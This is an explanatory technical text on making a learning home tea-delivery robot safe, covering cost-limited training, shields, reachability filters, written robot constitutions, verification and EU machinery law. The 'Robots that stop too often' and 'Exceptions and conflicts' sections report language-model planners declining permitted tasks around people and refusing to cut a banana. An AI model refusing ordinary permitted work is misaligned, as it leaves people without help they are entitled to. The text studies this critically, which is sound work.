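Suppose the tea robot's designers want a firm rule that the robot never holds a full, hot cup less than a metre from a small child. In a planner, they would add the rule as a precondition. A trained network has no list of preconditions, but designers can build the rule into the training, enforce it with a separate program between the network and the motors, or write it in English for a language model that oversees the robot.

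### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers state how much harm is acceptable, instead of guessing a penalty for each collision. Each step produces a reward *r* and one or more costs *c*, such as 1 for bumping into a person. Training then looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ⱼ,ₜ] ≤ *d*ⱼ for *j* = 1, …, *m*,

where *d*ⱼ is the budget for the *j*th of *m* costs. A common way to solve this is to give each cost a price and subtract price × cost from the reward. The training program raises the price while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget, so it finds the penalty by itself.

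In the earlier example of the robot's two routes to the sofa, the short route saves time worth 0.2 in reward, but the robot bumps into someone on 2% of those trips. If the limit is 0.01 bumps per trip and the long route causes none, the penalty for each bump settles at 10, which makes the two routes equally good. The best policy then takes the short route on half its trips, which brings the robot exactly to the limit. So when a riskier route saves time, a robot trained this way bumps into people as often as the limit allows, even if it could do so less often.

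A limit that averages 0.01 bumps per trip allows ten bumps in a thousand trips, or one every ten days if the robot delivers ten cups a day. The average also ignores who gets bumped. If a hundred homes each have ten deliveries, all ten bumps could happen in the one home with a toddler. If every handover carries some risk, a limit of zero keeps the robot on its dock, as a huge penalty for bumps would.

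Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this kind of training to vision-language-action models. They listed safety requirements, provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and trained the policy with limits on a penalty score for safety violations. They then tested it on long tasks that involved moving around and handling objects. The total penalty was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, or about a sixth as large, and task success was 3.85% higher.

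Later systems try to reduce the remaining violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on average cost tend to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its training program estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If so, the program trains the robot to earn reward, and near unsafe states it trains the robot to recover. Across five benchmarks, violation costs were 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 0.13 higher. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so costs need no hand labelling, but the model can make mistakes like those that led to a robot arm being rewarded for opening the wrong drawer. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts safety costs with a video world model, a network that generates the video likely to follow an action. The policy can then learn from predicted collisions rather than real ones.

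It can be hard to tell from separate success and violation rates how often a robot completes a task without breaking a rule. If a robot finishes 90% of its deliveries and breaks a rule on 10%, anywhere from 80% to 90% of its deliveries could be both finished and free of violations. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which re-tests SafeVLA's policies on simulated tasks, therefore counts a "safe success" only when the robot completes the task with no violations.

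Researchers also disagree about how firm these limits are. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) distinguishes SafeVLA's explicit constraints from a penalty added afterwards. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning typically still treats safety as a soft objective, because nothing enforces the limit while the robot is working. The objection is right about what training can guarantee, since even training that meets the budget exactly does so on average over the training situations, and a customer's house may contain a different mix.

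### A shield around the policy

A shield checks a robot's actions while it works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, which lists what could happen after each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. If *p* stands for "the robot is holding a full cup less than a metre from the child", the rule is G ¬*p*, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

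A program then treats the situation as a game that the robot wins if it never breaks the rule, no matter what happens around it. Suppose the robot and the child are in a narrow hallway. Each second, the robot can drive one metre forward or wait, and it needs two seconds to put the cup on a shelf. The child can crawl up to one metre towards the robot each second.

The program starts with every distance at which the robot is still obeying the rule, which means one metre or more. At one metre, the child could come too close whatever the robot does, so the program removes that distance. At two metres, waiting could bring the child to one metre and the other actions are no better, so the program removes that too. At three metres, the robot can still put the cup down in time. The shield permits only actions after which the robot can be sure of keeping the rule:

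| Distance to the child | Drive on | Wait | Put the cup down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres or more | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 4 metres | blocked | permitted | permitted |
| 3 metres | blocked | blocked | permitted |
| 1 or 2 metres | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At two metres the robot hasn't broken the rule, but it may already be too late to avoid breaking it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge.

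Engineers can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. Either way, the policy can still select any safe action. The guarantee holds during and after training. It doesn't depend on how the policy works inside, so the same shield still applies if the company retrains the network or the robot goes on learning in the house.

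But the guarantee holds only if the simplified model allows for everything that can happen around the robot. If the child can run at two metres per second, the table is wrong. The robot would then need five metres to put the cup down safely and eight metres to drive on, so in a small flat it could hardly move with a full cup. If the child can step out of a doorway two metres ahead, no shield can guarantee the rule.

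Engineers can apply the same idea to a language model that proposes whole steps. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Safety Chip, a system that checks proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks any that break them and prompts the model again.

### Can the robot still avoid a spill?

Whole metres and seconds are good enough for a child in a hallway, but too coarse for tea sloshing in a cup. Another kind of safety filter works with continuous quantities. Engineers define a margin *l*(*z*) for each state *z*, which is positive while things are going well and negative once the robot has failed. For the tea, the margin could be the number of centimetres between the liquid and the rim. *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out the usual calculation:

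*V*(*z*) = min{*l*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z′*)},

where *z′* is the state after action *a*. *V* is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. When *V* is negative, failure is no longer avoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the tea is 2 cm below the rim as the robot drives towards a wall. If the robot starts braking now, the tea will rise to 0.5 cm below the rim at worst, so *V* is 0.5. If it speeds up first, even the gentlest stop before the wall will spill some tea, and *V* drops to −0.3. The filter allows the policy's action if *V* would still be above a threshold, say 0.2, afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action it has available.

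This calculation, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, gives a guarantee when there are exact equations for how the robot and its surroundings move. But there are no convenient equations for some situations, such as a moving arm carrying a cup of tea. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore uses a world model that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change after each action. A classifier learns which latent states count as failures, and reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates *V*. In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so the filter relies on an approximation and no longer has a guarantee.

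These filters are most likely to fail in situations unlike their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that the world model's predictions can be too optimistic in an unfamiliar scene. The filter may then miss new kinds of failure, and even kinds it learned about in training. If all the training cups were mugs, for example, the filter might overestimate how fast the robot can safely turn while carrying a shallow teacup.

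A practical advantage of learned filters is that users may be able to change them. In *AnySafe* (2025), the forbidden condition is an input, and the filter avoids any state similar enough to it in the latent space. A family could forbid the robot to hold drinks over a new laptop without retraining the filter. The rule would also protect a tablet if the network represented the two situations as similar enough.

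### Rules written in English

A shield for the rule "don't interrupt guests who are comforting each other" would need a formal test for whether guests are comforting each other, but a language model can work from the sentence as written. Engineers call a list of such rules a robot constitution and put it at the start of each request to the model.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV to test this. Some of its questions start from photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes good, bad and neutral instructions for the scene. Other questions come from American hospital records of injuries, and the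 rest are moral dilemmas. The model being tested judges whether each instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgments.

The researchers also generated constitutions from the same kinds of scenes. For each scene, a model proposed a rule that would prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program merged the rules and left out duplicates. It then amended them by having a language model invent a case that breaks a rule and revise the rule to cover it. These are some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model:

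| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written rules, amended once by the program | 929 | 88.8% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic, an AI company | 559 | 86.4% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% |
| None | 0 | 83.6% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best result of 84.3%, for the 128 generated rules. This averages the 87.7% with a lower score from a stress test in which they told the model to treat good as bad. Long constitutions did better in the stress test because a specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, relies less on the model's own judgment. In ordinary use, two short rules did at least as well. The generated rules and Anthropic's principles differ by 1.3 points, or about 15 of the 1,140 human-labelled questions if each counts equally,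 so the gap could be due to chance. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it answered a vaguer question.

Most of these questions were in text or could be answered without looking closely at the picture, but a robot has to apply its rules to what its cameras show. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* using ASIMOV-2.0, which contains 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's abilities, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". On written scenes, three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment when an accident could be prevented, to within half a second, in only 56% of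 the videos.

The image test was even harder. When Jindal and colleagues asked models to point only to objects that the rule allowed, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on just 200 more examples, a Gemini Robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its general accuracy at pointing didn't change significantly.

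Newer tests put the model in charge of a working robot or of longer tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's other programs, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a separate benchmark, where the best of its reference models, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions on 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer sequences. The benchmarks are too different for these figures to measure progress since 2025, but a model that gets about four in ten decisions wrong can't be the only safeguard when a robot carries hot tea near a child.

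Some errors may come from vague wording. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) replaces phrases such as "slow down near people" with numbers, for example a limit of 30% of maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. Such a precise rule hardly needs a language model, because an ordinary program can check the distance and slow the motors. The language model is more useful for the guests in the hallway, where nobody can write the rule as a number.

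### When the detector misses the child

Every one of these methods relies on the robot recognising the child:

| Method | What happens if the robot misses the child |
|---|---|
| Training under a cost limit | The policy has nothing to react to and drives at its normal speed |
| Shield | The distance in its table is wrong, so it permits driving on |
| Learned safety filter | The latent state resembles an empty hallway, so *V* stays high |
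| Written rules | The language model finds no rule that applies |

If the robot meets the child 40 times a day and its detector misses one encounter in 200, it will fail to apply the rule 40 × 1/200 = 0.2 times a day, or about once every five days. The shield's proof gives no protection in these encounters, though most will end harmlessly because the child won't be in the way.

Taking more pictures doesn't necessarily help, because the detector's errors can be correlated. If a child is half hidden by a blanket, the detector may miss the child in every picture.

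A camera that has failed completely is much easier to deal with than a working one whose images the software misreads. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the robot must stop if its camera disconnects, because the camera is not a safety-rated sensor, but that rule doesn't cover misread images. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only when the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's feature for detecting people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

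Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The protection they provide depends on how often they fail together. If a second detector also missed one encounter in 200, independently of the first, both would miss the same encounter once in 40,000, or about once every 1,000 days. But if it missed a tenth of the encounters that the first one missed, both would fail about once every 50 days. A second program using the same camera would probably miss many of the same encounters as the first, so a different kind of sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, would add more protection.

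### Robots that stop too often

Critics can object that a robot with enough limits will be safe mainly because it does very little. *LEASH* (2026) measured this most clearly, by testing general-purpose models as planners for a robot arm. In simulated tasks with a person present, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined. On the physical arm, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving. The researchers suspect that safety rules built into the models make them too cautious around people. A tea robot is useless if it won't move when somebody is in the room. Each planner had only one physical run per task, so the exact refusal rate is uncertain.

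Caution didn't reliably prevent harm either. In the simulated tasks with a person, Gemini 4 Argon completed 8 of 36 runs safely, left 24 unfinished without causing harm and caused harm in the other 4.

The safety checks that LEASH adds accounted for only 0.66% of the cost of a run and increased the average running time by 3.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With these checks, planners lifted the physical arm in a few runs, but they still completed none of the tasks with a person present.

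Limits don't always reduce success. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both report that success rose as violations fell. This may be because a collision often spoils the task too, as when the robot knocks over the cup it was sent to fetch. Training in both papers also rewarded finishing the task, whereas a general-purpose model's tendency to refuse may have come from conversations unrelated to robots.

Some loss is still unavoidable when the robot can't tell a dangerous scene from a harmless one. Suppose engineers make the child detector more sensitive. It then misses one encounter in 1,000 instead of one in 200, but it also mistakes a large teddy bear for a child on two deliveries a day. The robot fails to apply the rule about once every 25 days instead of every five. But the family gets two cold cups of tea a day and may switch the rule off.

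### Exceptions and conflicts

Even a robot that recognises everything correctly can apply a rule where it makes no sense. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot following Asimov's First Law to the letter might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. In a live test of their system, a model rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers don't count the egg as a mistake, since people disagree about using animals for food.

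Amending the rules helps with such cases but makes the limits less firm. Sermanet and colleagues' program changed the First Law so that a robot may cause some harm to minimise harm overall. That permits the surgery, but the robot now has to weigh one harm against another, which a fixed limit was meant to avoid. A tea robot with the same amendment could decide that a small risk to the toddler is better than leaving somebody without a drink.

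Rules can also conflict. Suppose the designers add a second rule, that the robot must never stop in a doorway, and the child crawls towards the robot while it is in one. The rules now forbid it both to drive on and to stop. If the shield's model includes doorways, the program that builds the shield will find that no strategy satisfies both rules, and the designers can fix the problem before the robot reaches a customer. With written rules, the conflict may first appear in somebody's house, where the language model will decide what the robot does. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work.

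Designers could sensibly put a few physical limits, such as those on hot drinks near children, in a shield or filter, and let the language model add restrictions but never remove any. An adult would then have to approve any exception. Even if the child is sitting safely in a high chair, the robot would stop at the kitchen door and ask, which takes a few seconds. This works badly in an emergency when no adult can answer, so the designers still have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. They can avoid some of these decisions by changing the task, for example by putting a spill-proof lid on the cup so that the robot could pass much closer to the child without breaking the rule.

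## How can learned robot behaviour be checked, and rechecked after it changes?

Designers who put a rule about hot drinks into the tea robot still need evidence that the robot follows it, and new evidence whenever its behaviour changes, whether it learned something in the house or received an update. They can prove facts about the program that makes its decisions, inspect its interpretation of an instruction before it moves, ask it what it would do in an imagined situation, or run trials and count the failures.

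### Proving what the robot will decide

A model checker is a program that explores every way another program could run, for every combination of inputs, and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds in every case, including those nobody thought to test. The method suits BDI programs because they choose between written plans using a fairly short list of beliefs. The BDI language Gwendolen works with a model checker called Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF).

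In a slightly simplified version of Gwendolen, two of the tea robot's plans might look like this:

```
+!at(sofa) : {B at(kitchen), ~B guests(hall)} <- drive(hall), drive(sofa);
+!at(sofa) : {B at(kitchen), B guests(hall)}  <- drive(playroom), drive(sofa);
```

Each line starts with an event, here a new goal of being at the sofa. The braces list beliefs the robot must have (`B`) or must lack (`~B`) for the plan to apply, and the actions come after the arrow. The robot normally goes through the hall, but goes through the playroom if it believes guests are in the way.

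The designers require that the robot never chooses `drive(playroom)` with a full cup while it believes a child is there. Guests, child and full cup can each be present or absent, which gives the model checker eight cases. The robot breaks the requirement in one of them, when guests are in the hall, a child is in the playroom, and it takes the full cup through the playroom. The designers add `~B child(playroom)` to the second plan, and the requirement holds in all eight cases. But if they also require the robot to respond to every request, the checker will find a new failure, since neither plan applies when both routes are occupied. A third plan, to wait and tell the person on the sofa, fixes that.

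Real programs have far more cases. If those three facts can change before each of four decisions, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible histories. Twenty yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations at a single moment. Model checkers save work by merging histories that lead to the same state, but engineers still usually apply them only to the program that chooses between plans, and not to the camera software or the motors.

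The proof therefore covers what the robot decides given its beliefs, not what happens in the house. If the camera misses the child, the robot can drive through the playroom without breaking the requirement, because the requirement concerns only what the robot believes. The proof does rule out decisions that break the requirement as a cause of accidents, so engineers investigating a near miss can concentrate on the camera and the driving skill.

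Learning in one part of a robot can also affect decisions made in another. *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a shorter route or by one with fewer doorways. Its wheels slip on a fifth of its moves. A lower layer learns the cost of each movement and passes it to a planner, which chooses the route. As the learned costs change, the planner can switch routes even though nobody has edited the planner. A proof about the route would have to cover every cost the lower layer might learn, or engineers would have to repeat it when the costs changed. The paper formally describes how such layers interact, as a basis for proving properties of the whole robot.

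### When an action stops working

A robot may also have to change its plans because an action no longer does what its description predicts. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, designed an architecture for this. The robot's self-model marks each action as functional, suspect or deprecated, alongside its preconditions and effects. The process works as follows:

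1. While an action runs, the program compares its effects with the expected ones. A trip that takes too much time or energy can also count as a failure.
2. An action that starts failing becomes suspect, and repeated failures make it deprecated. After an isolated failure, the robot simply tries again.
3. For a deprecated action, a planner looks for other actions that would achieve the same result.
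4. If it finds none, or the substitute is too slow or uses too much energy, the robot learns a new action description.
5. The planner patches the affected plan, and AJPF checks the patched plan before the robot uses it.

Their example is a Mars rover whose route to a rock sample is blocked. The rover finds another route, or learns that the trip now takes longer. They repair the plan with a method from Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*. That method had no way to detect the failure.

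The 2020 proposal has substantial limits. The learning algorithm could not be verified, so the proof would cover only the patched plan, and the robot might violate a requirement while it was learning. Stringer and colleagues considered the design unsuitable where learning from failure is unsafe, as with drones, and recommended a controlled stop instead. The design also seems unsuitable for a robot carrying scalding tea past people. The researchers assumed that every report the robot receives is correct, and did not specify how many times a failure must occur to count as "persistent" or which repairs are small enough not to need a new check.

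They have since built much of it. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, a 2023 conference paper, add a log of recent actions to Gwendolen. Each action has its own failure threshold, and the log has a fixed length so that occasional failures over a long period don't add up. Once the recent failures pass the threshold, a program gives each one a weight, starting at 1 for the oldest, and adds up the weights of identical results. The result with the highest total becomes the action's new expected effect. Their worked example, transferred to the tea robot's trip through the hall, looks like this:

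| Trip | Where the robot ended up | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | Sofa | Success | none |
| 2 | Playroom | Failure | 1 |
| 3 | Playroom | Failure | 2 |
| 4 | Kitchen, where it started | Failure | 3 |
| 5 | Kitchen, where it started | Failure | 4 |

"Ends up in the playroom" scores 3 and "nothing changes" scores 7, so the robot concludes that setting off through the hall now leaves it in the kitchen. A planner then repairs the delivery plan, most obviously by sending the robot through the playroom. The designers had proved that the robot never takes a full cup past the child. If the original plans never used the playroom, that proof was correct when they made it, but the repaired plan can break the requirement.

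Running AJPF again would reveal this before the robot set off. In the 2023 system, however, the robot patches its plans and returns to sensing its surroundings without a new check. *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the system further, also does not list renewed verification among its four main contributions. Stringer reports an average increase of 55% in agents completing their missions in simulated tests after failures on every available action. Stringer also warns that changing an agent's program while it runs can be dangerous because the consequences are unpredictable.

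The 2023 method replaces an action's effects but leaves its preconditions unchanged, so if the designers make "no child in the playroom" a precondition of driving there with a full cup, the planner has to satisfy it in every repair. They would still want the new check, in case they forgot a precondition.

The self-model also detects a change only when an action stops producing an expected effect. If the robot starts brushing against people on its way to the sofa but still gets there, "the robot is at the sofa" is still true, so the self-model still classifies the action as functional.

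### Inspecting the plan before the robot moves

Some robots turn spoken instructions into plans that nobody wrote in advance, so a person needs a way to check each plan as it arises. Quartey describes a system for this called LIMP (Language Instruction Grounding for Motion Planning). Suppose somebody tells the tea robot, "Bring the cup to the left of the kettle to the sofa, and stay out of the playroom on the way." A language model first translates this into temporal logic, roughly

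F(near[*cup*] ∧ F(pick[*cup*] ∧ F(near[*sofa*] ∧ F release[*cup*, *sofa*]))) ∧ (¬near[*playroom*] U near[*sofa*]),

where *cup* is short for `cup::isleftof(kettle)`, F means "eventually" and U means "until". Vision models then look for cups and kettles in pictures the robot took earlier, and a program keeps only the cups to the left of a kettle. The planner works through the formula step by step, marking places on the map as goals or as areas to avoid, and looks for a path that treats the areas to avoid as obstacles.

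Before the robot moves, the user sees the list of objects and a plain-English version of each step, and can send a correction to the language model. This check is valuable because the planner guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula. If the language model leaves out the playroom, a plan that goes through it still satisfies the formula.

LIMP's first translations were right more often than two alternatives on complicated instructions, but often wrong all the same. Quartey and colleagues tested 150 instructions in five real environments and counted a plan as successful if it met every condition in the instruction. NLMap-SayCan has a language model list the steps, and Code as Policies has it write a program. Both received LIMP's tools for finding objects and paths:

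| Instructions | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Indirect or complex wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complicated order and avoidance | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| The same, with spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

These figures measure plans before any correction by a user, and all three systems used GPT-4, which is now an old model. LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on requests where the robot has to guess what the speaker wants, such as a request to put some fruit the speaker would like on the sofa.

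LIMP has several limits that matter in a home. It handles requirements that a finite trip can satisfy, such as avoiding the playroom until the robot reaches the sofa, but not a permanent ban. It judges "left of" from the origin of its map, so someone who asks for the cup on the left while facing the counter from the other side could get the wrong one. Misidentified objects were the main source of error in locating things. Users could see these mistakes in a 3D view but could not correct them there. The home also has to stay as it was when the robot took its pictures, which is unrealistic with a crawling child.

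Quartey relaxes the last assumption with REALM, which updates the map after each planned action. In a simulated garden, a robot moved a ball from under a table to a spot beside a conifer. For the next instruction, REALM located the ball within 2 cm of its predicted place and 3.7 metres from the old one. But the pictures of the garden after the move were synthetic, so the test could not show whether a real robot would have put the ball there. A prediction based on the robot's own plan also doesn't help when someone outside the plan moves, such as a toddler.

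### Skills that predict their own effects

Once the robot starts moving, the planner needs to know whether each skill has done its job. PACTS (Predicate-Action Skills), also in Quartey's dissertation, trains one network to produce the movements *x* together with the predicates *z* that should become true along the way, given the camera image *o*:

*p*(*x*, *z* | *o*)

Generating an action and its predicted outcome together matters when a robot can perform a skill in more than one way. Suppose the robot grips a cup by the handle half the time, which keeps it upright, and by the rim half the time, which tips it. Two separate networks could each get these proportions right, but if they sampled independently, the predicted outcome would be wrong for the chosen grip half the time. A joint model can learn which outcome goes with which grip.

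In a simulated task, a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks through. With one common training method and network design, PACTS earned an average reward of 1.00 over seven runs, compared with 0.83 for a network that produced only movements. Its predicate predictions were 93.8% accurate, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor. On two more realistic simulated tasks, in a kitchen and at a coffee machine, PACTS predicted predicates more accurately in two of four configurations and less accurately in the other two.

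The predictions also let a planner recover from unexpected changes. In one case, someone closed the barrier while the robot was pushing a block. The predicted predicates changed, the planner detected that its plan no longer applied, and the robot reopened the barrier. Quartey and colleagues also showed a physical robot packing chosen subsets of coloured cubes after demonstrations in which people always packed all four.

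However, the planner receives a prediction made before the movement rather than a measurement made afterwards, so if the cup slips, the error can last until a new image corrects it. A predicate score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. People also have to supply the predicates, and the skill reports only on those.

### Asking the robot what it would do

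An outsider can investigate what a robot's actions require and achieve even if the company selling it doesn't reveal its program. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) do this by asking the robot about imagined situations. Each question gives a starting state and a sequence of actions, and the robot answers with how many of the actions it could carry out and what state it would end up in.

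In the earlier example of conservative learning, the tea robot needed three days of picking up cups to learn that the kitchen door didn't have to be open. One question can settle this: could the robot carry out `pick-up` if it and the cup were in the kitchen, its hand was empty and the door was closed? If it could, an open door isn't a precondition.

A program chooses the questions. An action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false or not depend on it, and may make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities per fact, so the six facts in the cup example allow 9⁶ = 531,441 versions of `pick-up`. To avoid checking every version, the program takes two candidate models that differ in one requirement or effect, uses a planner to find a question on which their predictions differ, and discards the model that the answer contradicts. With six requirements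 and six effects to determine, each with three options, 24 questions are enough if each answer eliminates one option.

To reassess a robot after an update, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, 2022) compare its old action model with some observed behaviour of the changed robot, identify the parts of the model that may no longer be right, and ask only about those. If the updated tea robot carries cups with the lid off, for instance, the questions can concentrate on lids. This reduces the questioning only if most of the robot has stayed the same, and an outsider may need to observe a good range of behaviour to find out which parts have changed.

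The method's weak point is that the robot needs a simulator or some other way of predicting what it would do to answer the questions. If the simulator leaves out spills, the action model will too. The basic method also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. A vision-language-action model that goes straight from images to movements may be unable to answer the questions itself, but engineers could run it in a simulator of the house and get the answers from there.

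### How many trials are enough?

Trials don't require access to the robot's program, and their results include the effects of the camera, the motors and the floor. They can show that a failure is probably rare, but not that it never happens.

Suppose the robot fails on a fraction *p* of trips, independently each time. The chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, engineers need enough trips that a robot at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

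(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trips with no failures, or about 4,740 trips if one fails. In the mock living room test, the robot came too close to a doll on 2 of 1,000 trips. That result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.63%, roughly three times the observed rate.

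Testing for a failure rate below 0.1% is feasible. It requires 3,000 clean trips, which at two minutes each take 100 hours, or ten hours with ten robots. But a robot that delivers ten cups a day and fails once in 1,000 trips fails about every 100 days, and 10,000 such robots would have about 100 failures a day. If a failure means a burn, the company might want a limit of one failure in a million trips, which would require three million clean trips, or 100,000 hours.

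Engineers need fewer trials if they stage the dangerous situation in every one. If a child is near the route on 1% of ordinary trips, 3,000 trips with a crawling doll near the route provide as many encounters as 300,000 ordinary trips. The engineers then have to consider whether the robot treats the doll as it would treat a child.

### What an update or a new home does to the count

The calculation assumes that all the deliveries come from the same robot in the same mix of situations, so an update can reset the count to zero. A robot that learns every night makes only ten deliveries with each version, and ten deliveries without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

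Some evidence remains valid after an update. The proof behind a run-time shield still holds when the network changes. Engineers can also feed images recorded by the old version to the new one, compare the resulting movements, and repeat the physical trials where they differ most. This comparison finds changes only in situations the old version encountered, and a robot that behaves differently will get into different situations.

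A new home causes a different problem, because trips in one home aren't independent evidence about others. Suppose engineers run 100 trips without a failure in each of 30 homes. If failures come from something fixed in a home, such as a glass table that the camera can't see, the sample size is 30 homes rather than 3,000 trips. The same formula then gives an upper limit of about 10%, so up to one home in ten could have a hazard that none of the trials included. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes, which was a large trial for a home robot.

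### Which requirements can engineers state precisely enough?

Requirements about physical safety are the easiest to make precise, but each method needs them in a different form:

| Method | A requirement it can check | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The robot never chooses the playroom with a full cup while it believes a child is there | The plans, the possible beliefs and a formula |
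| Inspecting the interpretation | On this trip, the robot stays out of the playroom until it reaches the sofa | Objects and places the robot can recognise, and a user who reads the summary |
| Questioning | The robot can't lift a cup unless the lid is on | Predicates, and a robot or simulator that can answer |
| Trials | The robot comes within a metre of a crawling doll on fewer than one trip in 1,000 | The scenes and a way to measure the distance |

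A user's preferences are harder to put in a formula. If somebody asks for "tea the way I like it", no model checker can prove that the robot will get it right. The robot can show how it interprets the request, for example as strong tea with a little milk, and let the person correct it.

Norms vary a great deal in this respect. Arnold and colleagues give the example of two people taking turns to receive the first cup, which is easy to express in temporal logic but can't be expressed by an ordinary reward. A model checker could prove that the robot's plans alternate between the two people, as long as the robot is right about who was served first yesterday.

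Nobody has a comparable formula for not interrupting guests who are comforting each other. Engineers can prove that the robot waits whenever it classifies a conversation as private, but they need trials to find out how often that classification is right. In these trials, people judge recordings of the conversations. If two judges disagree about 5% of the recordings, 3,000 trips can't establish a failure rate of 0.1%, because the judges don't agree on what counts as a failure.

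## What do law and safety standards require of robots that learn?

Safety law for robots deals mainly with injury, which is easier to establish than whether a robot was wrong to interrupt a conversation. The main European text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still work under the 2006 directive that it replaces. Robots that reached the market under the directive can stay on sale after the regulation applies.

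The regulation may not cover the tea robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The regulation's definitions don't include "household appliance", so a manufacturer could argue that a home robot with Wi-Fi is one. What follows assumes that the authorities treat the tea robot as machinery.

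### When an outside body must assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machinery themselves, but for some products they need a notified body, an independent organisation officially appointed to assess them. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for a safety component that relies on machine learning to perform a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, the requirement covers only that system.

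A safety function carries out a protective measure, so its failure could increase the risk. If the tea robot has a learned detector that makes it stop when it detects a child, that detector performs a safety function. The network that controls the grip on the cup and chooses the route does not, although its mistakes could scald somebody. An outside assessor would therefore have to examine the detector, but not necessarily the network.

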